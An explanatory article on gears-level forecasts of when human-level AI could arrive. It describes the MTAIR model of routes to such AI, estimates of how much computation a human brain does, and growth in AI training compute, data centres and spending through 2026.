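# Mechanistic models of the routes to human-level AI: the hardware and software each would need

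## What is a gears-level model of a route to human-level AI?

A mechanistic model of AI progress, which forecasters in this field often call "gears-level", is a forecast of when the hardware and software could be ready for each way people might build human-level AI. These routes include scaled-up deep learning (training ever larger artificial neural networks on ever more data), hybrids that combine a neural network with explicit rules and symbols, and whole brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces the workings of a scanned brain.

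Most forecasts of human-level AI work differently. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, scenarios and models built around computing power. In the latest large survey it covers, the experts' median date for human-level AI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from one year before. A median can't show what caused this shift, such as a changed belief about chips or algorithms, or whether the respondents had the same kind of machine in mind.

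The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) is the fullest attempt to model the routes themselves. Its team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, began publishing the model in July 2021. The team drew its hardware estimates from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, in which she estimated the computation needed to train a human-level system from comparisons with the brain, a human lifetime and evolution.

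### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the term "inside view" for anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. They argued that it makes forecasts too optimistic because people treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. Their inside-view estimates, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The team disregarded this outside view,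 carried on, and finished some eight years later.

An outside view is based on what happened in a "reference class" of comparable cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* cites the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that planners should use reference classes alongside their traditional methods.

The MTAIR team sketched a calculation of this kind for AI. Take some ambitious projects that scientists pursued in earnest: nuclear energy (about 8 years), the internet (perhaps 30) and a cure for cancer (about 50, without success). That makes two successes in 88 years of effort, or one per 44 years, which is about 2.3% a year. But a long run of failure suggests a hard problem and should lower the figure. So the team set the chance of success in any given year at

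1 / (Y + m)

where Y is the number of years people have already tried, and m is a constant, here 44, which makes success about as likely as not within the first 44 years. Counting from 1956, the conventional birth year of AI research, the chance for 2022 comes to 1/(66 + 44), or about 0.9%.

The three projects were only an illustration, but they show that the method uses no information about computers. It would give the same answer for any other grand project that scientists had taken up in 1956 and not yet finished. The answer also depends heavily on the choice of reference class. When the team used the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions instead, the chance for 2022 fell to about 0.3%.

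### What the gears are

The word "gears" comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its wiki entry *gears level* traces the term to *Gears in understanding*, a post by Valentine, who presents it as already in use at CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning.

Valentine's main example is a closed box with one gear visible on the left and another on the right. If someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, it seems from outside that the right gear could turn either way, and the best anyone can do is ask people who have looked in. Opening the box reveals a simple chain of meshed gears. Each gear turns the opposite way to its neighbour, so the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. Surprises also become informative, because only a few things could explain the right gear turning the "wrong" way, such as a gear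 that slides along a track instead of turning.

Valentine offers three tests for how far a model has this property:

- If the model turned out to be false, how much else could one infer from the failure?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value?
- If someone forgot the value of one variable, could they work it out again from the others?

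A pupil who carries the 1 in 25 + 18 only because the teacher said so gets the right answer but fails all three tests. If the pupil forgot the rule, they couldn't work it out again from anything else they know, whereas someone who knows that the 1 stands for ten could.

Two cautions from the same post matter for AI forecasting. A model can have gears to a greater or lesser degree, and a tightly connected model can still be wrong. A gears-level model is also different from an inside view, though forecasters tend to conflate the two. The numbers on the slips of paper in Kahneman's meeting were inside views with almost no gears, because the estimates had no stated parts that anyone could check or replace.

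### The target and the units

MTAIR's target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can quickly learn to. The machines may do this individually or collectively, so a large set of specialised systems could qualify. The definition excludes manual work but includes the work of managers, scientists and company founders, which requires a good deal of social skill.

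Surveys define HLMI more strictly. Sarma and colleagues give the survey definition as machines outperforming humans at every task. The survey with the 2047 median for HLMI also included a question about the full automation of labour, for which the median was 2116. The 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding targets is a good reason to check definitions before comparing forecasts.

The word "compute" needs even more care. In ordinary use it covers processing power and hardware in general, and that hides two different quantities. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP is the unit for an amount of computation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the unit for speed. Time connects them:

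total FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds

Training a system requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, while running it requires a rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Suppose, with round numbers for illustration, that a system takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP/s to run at the pace of a human worker. A cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would finish the training in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. A single processor that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s could run the trained system at that pace, but would need more than 300 years to train it.

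A route can stall for lack of total computation (FLOP) or speed (FLOP/s). Deep learning and artificial evolution both involve an enormous search before they produce anything useful, and the total FLOP of that search is the main obstacle. Whole brain emulation replaces most of the search with a scan, so its hardware question is whether a computer has enough FLOP/s to run the result. An emulation's FLOP/s can be compared with the FLOP of a large training run only after specifying how long the emulation will run.

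Algorithms improve as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. To measure it on the same scale as hardware, they use "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, then 10^25 FLOP used three years after the base year is equivalent to 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the base year. Cotra's report counted algorithmic progress as extra training compute, while the MTAIR team reduced the compute requirement instead. Either method gives the same result, but using both would count the progress twice. The gains are also specific to the method that produced them. A technique that halves the compute needed to train a language model does not reduce the compute needed to simulate a neuron,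 so no single figure for effective compute applies to every route.

### How the MTAIR model fits together

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes MTAIR as an attempt to map the key hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from AI. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The routes to HLMI are one part of the map. Other parts cover how fast capabilities would grow after HLMI, which safety research might help, and how things could go wrong.

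Within the part on routes, a hardware module supplies the compute available to a single HLMI project in each year, which is the project's likely budget divided by the price of computation. Each route has its own hardware requirement, which the team derived for most routes from "anchors" such as the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. Each also has its own software requirement, meaning whatever data, algorithms or scientific knowledge the route lacks today. The dates then follow from two rules:

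date of a route = the later of (hardware ready, software ready)

date of HLMI = the earliest date among the routes

The team modelled six named routes and a remainder:

- Evolutionary algorithms: programs vary and compete over many generations, in anything from today's evolutionary search to a direct simulation of natural evolution.
- Current deep learning with ordinary advances: large neural networks start out nearly blank and learn from data through many small adjustments, as they do now.
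- Hybrid statistical-symbolic systems: engineers marry statistical learning to symbolic methods that they design on purpose.
- The cognitive-science approach: researchers build in what psychology knows about how people, and children in particular, learn and think, probably on top of deep learning.
- Whole brain emulation: a computer runs a model of a brain, either a particular person's or a generic human one, connected to a real or virtual body.
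- Neuromorphic AI: engineers copy low-level features of the brain, such as realistic neurons, without assembling them into anything like a human mind.
- Other methods: a catch-all for routes that nobody has proposed yet.

For emulation, the team also included legal and social barriers that a project would have to overcome even if it had the technology, because they thought many people would find emulation disturbing or ethically fraught.

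A made-up case shows how the two rules behave. Say route A has its hardware in 2030 and its software in 2045, while route B has its software in 2040 and its hardware in 2050. Route A then arrives in 2045, route B in 2050, and HLMI in 2045. Now let chip progress slow down, so that both hardware dates slip by eight years. Route B moves to 2058, but the date of HLMI stays where it was, because route A was waiting for software all along. If instead a breakthrough brings A's software forward to 2032, HLMI arrives in 2032 with the original chips and in 2038 with the slower ones. The same slowdown in chips costs nothing in one world and six years in the other. (The real model replaces single dates with probabilities, and the team planned to blend the result with outside-view estimates, but the logic is the same.)

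### What the detail buys and what it costs

Some forecasters use a trend line instead. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, by how long they would take a skilled human, and these forecasters extend the curve to the length they think full automation requires. If the curve bends next year, they won't be able to tell from the chart alone whether chips, money, data or ideas ran short. A model of routes represents each of these separately, so someone who learns that chip prices have stopped falling can change the hardware module and leave the rest alone.

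The structure also helps people find out what they disagree about. For example, it's a common opinion that current deep learning will never scale to HLMI, and the MTAIR model includes at least two reasons for holding it. One is that the algorithms would work with the right data or training environments, but nobody will manage to create those. Another is that the algorithms get stuck where evolution did not, so HLMI would take even more computation than the vast amount evolution used. Without the model, two people who hold the opinion for these different reasons might not notice the difference. The first should change their mind if someone builds a training environment that produces general skills, while the evidence against the second's view would be abilities that keep growing with compute and don't level off.

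An emulated brain and a giant neural network would need different safety work, and the rest of the MTAIR map depends on which comes first. Of the forecasting methods the team combined, only the model of routes predicts which kind of AI that will be. The outside-view calculations only estimate when it will arrive.

A gears-level model needs many inputs, and a trend line has an advantage here because somebody has measured the points on it. The hardware module alone needs the rate at which computation per dollar will grow on today's kind of chip, the year that growth ends, the growth rate after that, and a yearly chance that the later growth also stops. Other parts of the model need quantities that nobody has measured and perhaps nobody can, such as how lucky evolution was to produce human intelligence. For the catch-all route, the team counted six proposed methods in 65 years of AI research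 and inferred a 9% chance per year of a new one. The team acknowledged that someone who counted the methods differently would get a different number.

Some parts of the model are barely gears-level. For hybrid systems and for the cognitive-science approach, the team did not know how to model success in software and asked its readers for suggestions. As a stopgap, it assumed that success is more likely if small improvements in intelligence are easy to achieve near the human level. This may well be true, but it fails Valentine's third test, because a person who forgot the chance of success for hybrid software could not recover it from the rest of the diagram. The arrows are also looser than the gear metaphor suggests, since an arrow from one box to another means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. And because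 the arrows cannot form a loop, the model has difficulty representing feedback, such as early AI raising economic output, which then pays for more AI.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) presented the model as a preliminary version. The team divided the work into a qualitative map and a later stage, still largely a plan, in which experts would supply the numbers and a computer would draw from them at random many times to produce a spread of outcomes. The completed model was meant to produce, among other outputs, estimates of when HLMI would arrive.

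Later work has taken up parts of the plan. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to have AI systems extract formal probabilistic models from written arguments, which would remove much of the labour of drawing such maps by hand. Members of the MTAIR project also built a quantitative model of existential risk on top of the original map, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The experts they consulted gave wildly different probabilities, as is likely in any such exercise, though weather forecasters seldom disagree so much. The model therefore has two layers of uncertainty, one for the outcome and one for the spread of opinion among the experts.

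## How much computation does a human brain do?

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so nearly every route's hardware estimate starts from how much computation it does. Whole brain emulation uses this figure directly, because the computer has to keep up with the brain it models. For deep learning, Cotra assumed that a human-level network would need roughly as many FLOP/s to run as a brain, then estimated how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the seconds in a childhood gives the lifetime anchor, and adding up the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems gives the evolutionary anchor. If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of 100, the error carries through to all of these estimates.

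Cotra took the figure from Carlsmith, a colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. For the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the figure.

### What "the brain's FLOP/s" means

Brain cells exchange noisy electrical and chemical signals rather than doing floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation into a computer's terms, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can.

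He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You could work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the steel's job, but you still wouldn't know the smallest number that would do. It would also be unclear what it means to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

The estimate covers only the brain's inputs and outputs, so it leaves open whether such a computer would be conscious. It also makes the large assumption that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs.

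### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At a synapse the spike releases chemicals that push the next cell towards firing or away from it. The strength of that push is the synapse's weight, and much of learning seems to consist of changing the weights. A computer could imitate one push with a single addition, which suggests a formula:

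FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The low and high columns below are Carlsmith's inputs, and the middle column is their geometric mean.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The total spans four orders of magnitude, two from the number of FLOP per spike and one from each of the other two inputs. The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers only that single addition. The high figure of 100 covers an estimated 40 FLOP to reproduce how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for whatever else matters. Carlsmith thinks a similar amount, up to 100 FLOP per spike, would cover learning, though he counts this among his largest uncertainties.

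Earlier writers often assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain those rates. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the limit at 3.1. Recorded rates tend to be higher than energy limits would suggest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 per second in human cortex and hippocampus, though electrodes may disproportionately detect the most active cells. If the true average were 4, the top of the range would rise to 4 × 10^17.

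The choice of when to count computation at a synapse can change the estimate more than any of the formula's inputs. The formula counts it only when a spike arrives, whereas some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second, compared with at most once a second in the formula. The total is then at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith sees no need to count computation at a synapse where nothing is happening. That seems reasonable for standard signalling, but much of the case for a figure as low as 10^15 depends on it.

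Each neuron also has to combine its inputs, which determine whether it fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to redo this calculation at every time step. For 10^11 neurons, the simple units of an artificial neural network, updated 100 times a second, would need about 10^13 FLOP/s. A more realistic model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, would need about 10^15. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, would need about 10^17, and Carlsmith considers it more than enough. His ranges for synapses and for firing are the same, but this isn't independent confirmation, since by his own account he started from one FLOP per spike and checked what a margin on top of that would cover.

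### Scaling up from a piece of the brain

Another method starts with a piece of neural tissue whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast AI from trends in computer power, used the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first stage of vision. About a million nerve fibres leave it. He treated each fibre as reporting edges and movement in one small patch of the scene, and reckoned from his work on robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations:

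10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses. That gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain.

But the retina also does things besides finding edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce, and these networks need far more computation. Two that Carlsmith examined imply roughly 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Part of the gap is probably due to the task, since reproducing every spike is a stricter test than doing something useful with an image. The networks may also be larger than necessary.

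An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 recognises objects in photographs about as well as people do on a standard test, using about 10^9 FLOP per image, but nobody knows what share of the visual cortex does that job. In recordings from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys' brains, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half the cells. Carlsmith gives less weight to comparing brain regions with software that does the same job than to counting spikes, and takes the visual cortex only as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

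### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a ceiling. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

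The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Sandberg's published ceiling is 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives.

Converting erasures into FLOP/s also assumes that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP to reproduce the effect of each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bit operations per second. This range overlaps with the result from counting spikes, but the overlap may not mean much because bit operations and FLOP are different units.

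The last method compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. The research group AI Impacts estimated that between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 messages pass between the brain's neurons each second. It found that a few computers handle about 1.7 billion messages per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of processing power. If brains had the same ratio, their processing power would be about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, and Carlsmith did not vet the estimate.

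Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. He calls the range from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) instead gives his range as 10^15 to 10^21, which treats his best guess as the minimum and a figure he considers unlikely to be exceeded as the top of an ordinary range.

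### What else might count as computation

The strongest argument for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The simple formula treats them as wires, but real dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes.

In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of cortical cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that running it would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for a whole brain, which is about two million times his best guess for the brain. When the team removed the currents from one kind of receptor, NMDA, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty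 seems to come from those currents.

One reply is that the team itself expected a smaller network might be enough. Another is that the target was a model of a neuron, and it is disputed whether all of that model's detail matters for thinking. Finally, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though nobody could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's work.

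Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a more general argument based on the shape of the cell. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function takes perhaps 10 more. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result on, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of branches can't exceed the number of inputs, so branches could multiply the total by at most about 11. The argument's weakness is that it compares FLOP per time step. If the branches have to be recomputed every millisecond while synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, a few hundred branches could multiply the total computation by hundreds.

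*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applied the same test to models of human and rat neurons, and the networks copied the human models less accurately than the rat models at every depth tried. This makes it riskier to extrapolate from rodents, but a lower accuracy score can't be converted into a number of FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that otherwise takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figures.

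Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also seem to process some information. In zebrafish, one type appears to accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working, and then triggers a change in behaviour. The brain has about one glial cell per neuron (an older figure of ten to one was wrong), so if each did as much computation as a neuron, they would at most double the estimate. Each non-neuronal cell also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides are slow chemical signals that spread through groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. It's hard to see how signals this slow and diffuse could dominate the total, although slow processes interact with fast ones in ways that neuroscientists can't yet model well.

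The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the counting method to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, without knowing how it works. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10^14. Synapses might likewise be the wrong level at which to count. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so a program might be able to replace the whole network with something much simpler. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one, though he warns that the experts he met may also have leaned that way.

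### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly fall between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s, but few use new evidence about the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The result is 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a reference unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

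*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6 × 10^18 by another. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and by a neuron's maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. With an average rate of one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to allow for every neuron firing at its maximum rate at once, which the brain's energy supply could never support.

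### One chip and one brain

Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, at roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. That is about twice Carlsmith's best guess for the processing power needed to match a human brain. The top of his range would require about 50 chips, and the bottom a small fraction of one.

Memory changes the comparison a good deal. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and a B200 holds about 0.19 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 500 to 5,000 chips. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows several bytes per synapse and estimates six petabytes of storage and 3 × 10^18 bytes of traffic per second. The traffic figure assumes that every synapse updates 500 times a second. If synapses changed only when spikes arrived, about once a second, traffic would fall 500-fold, but storage would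 stay the same. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses of his brain simulation, so his program regenerated its anatomy at every time step. Software that did the brain's tasks in some other way might need much less memory, but then it might need fewer FLOP/s as well.

Raw speed is no longer the obvious obstacle. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could already perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. But training a model takes much more computation than using it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier from the 2010s, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, while training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

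## How much compute can one AI project get, and how fast is that growing?

For routes that depend on a huge search, such as deep learning, the hardware is ready in the first year when one project can afford the training run. MTAIR's hardware module divides the project's likely budget by the price of computation. In 2021 the team had to guess how both would change. Since then, budgets have grown much faster than prices have fallen.

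### The inputs to MTAIR's hardware module

To project the price of computation, the team started from its current cost and let computation per dollar grow for as long as "Moore's law" lasts. They used the term loosely to mean roughly exponential improvement in today's flat silicon chips; strictly, it refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling every year or two. They treated both the growth rate and the year it ends as uncertain.

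After that year, computation per dollar grows at a new rate. The growth might come from stacking circuits in three dimensions, optical computing, more specialised chips, or AI systems that help design hardware. Some forecasters expect growth to be as fast as before and others expect a plateau, so the team also included a yearly chance that growth stops permanently.

Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit will eventually cap computation per dollar, unless engineers can build reversible computers that avoid erasing bits. Today's chips are far from that cap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. That is more than 10^8 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each FLOP has to erase 1,000 bits, the gap is still more than 10^5. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*,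 a 2024 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by about 28% a year since 2010. At that rate, the smaller gap would take about 50 years to close.

On the budget side, the team set the 2021 figure to the cost of the most expensive AI project up to then. The budget follows the steep growth of recent years for a while, then rises only as fast as the world economy. There are two exceptions:

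- If companies race to build HLMI, the budget grows to about the share of world GDP that technology firms spend on research and development.
- If a government takes on a large project, the budget reaches about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project.

The team left out budget cuts, because it expected funding to recover before anyone reached HLMI.

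### From chips to a training run

To compare the module with real projects, we need to convert a number of chips into a total amount of computation:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers a check on the formula. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With 40% utilisation, the formula gives the same answer:

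16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (72 × 86,400) ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

For a much larger cluster, take Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which has 200,000 chips according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days at the same utilisation:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, could double this. The largest training run with a known estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would have taken the whole cluster about 72 days. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

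Estimates for the same model can differ widely. An older Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party page that draws on Epoch's database, lists it at about 4 × 10^26, six times as much. The same page puts the later GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25, so a company's largest training run is not always the one for its newest model. There may be no public estimates for the closed flagship models of 2026, some of which may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

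### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Bigger clusters explain a good part of this growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of that paper, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

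Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale, to longer runs, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Multiplying this by 2.5 gives 4.3, which is inside the confidence interval. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms would arrive before it finished. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs will then stop contributing to growth, and developers could make up for this only by adding chips faster.

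If the same trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, according to a projection in the paper quoted by PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimates that Colossus, the most expensive system in June 2025, had a little over $7 billion of hardware. To reach $200 billion in five years, the cost would have to nearly double every year. If performance grows 2.5-fold a year while cost doubles, performance per dollar improves by only about 1.3-fold a year.

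So most of the growth in the largest clusters has come from spending more. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the leading cluster could still almost double each year as long as spending kept growing at its recent pace. If spending grew by only 3% a year, in line with the world economy, the cluster would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, even if Moore's law held. For the next few years, then, the module's output depends more on when budgets stop growing at their recent pace than on when Moore's law ends.

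### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. The largest site's capacity rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The fitted trend is a 3.3-fold increase a year, though it is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch randomly varied the data to allow for errors in its estimates, most of the fitted trends fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

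Epoch expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to take the record in July with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and in November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described it as the world's largest. The formula above implies that a site this size could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if it ran only one job. That is roughly eight times the estimate for Grok 4. But data centres often run many jobs at once, and SpaceXAI rents some of its capacity to other companies.

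A different data center leads when they are ranked by electrical power, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. In 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity needed 13 megawatts.

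### Is anyone spending 1% of GDP?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $113 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 and $207 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Their guidance for all of 2026 totals $720–740 billion, by Fitzgerald's calculation in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

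To compare this with MTAIR's ceiling, we need the size of the US economy. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts first-quarter capital spending at about $150 billion, or about 2% of US output, which implies annual output of roughly $30 trillion. One per cent of that is about $300 billion, and the four companies together plan to spend more than twice that amount.

But they are four companies with many projects, and they build some of their data centres abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that their totals also include spending unrelated to AI, though the totals leave out some of the capacity the companies lease. A better comparison is AI-related investment within the US, which *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Investment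 in the entire American AI buildout was therefore slightly below the budget MTAIR allowed for one large government project.

The closest measure of a single project's budget is what one developer spends on computing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 commitment is about a sixth of the ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

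These sums pay for much more than a training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running all of them for a year at 40% utilisation would produce about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 40 times the largest known training run. OpenAI could not have put all of this compute into one model without closing its products and stopping its other research, but the total is a rough upper bound on what one company could get at the time.

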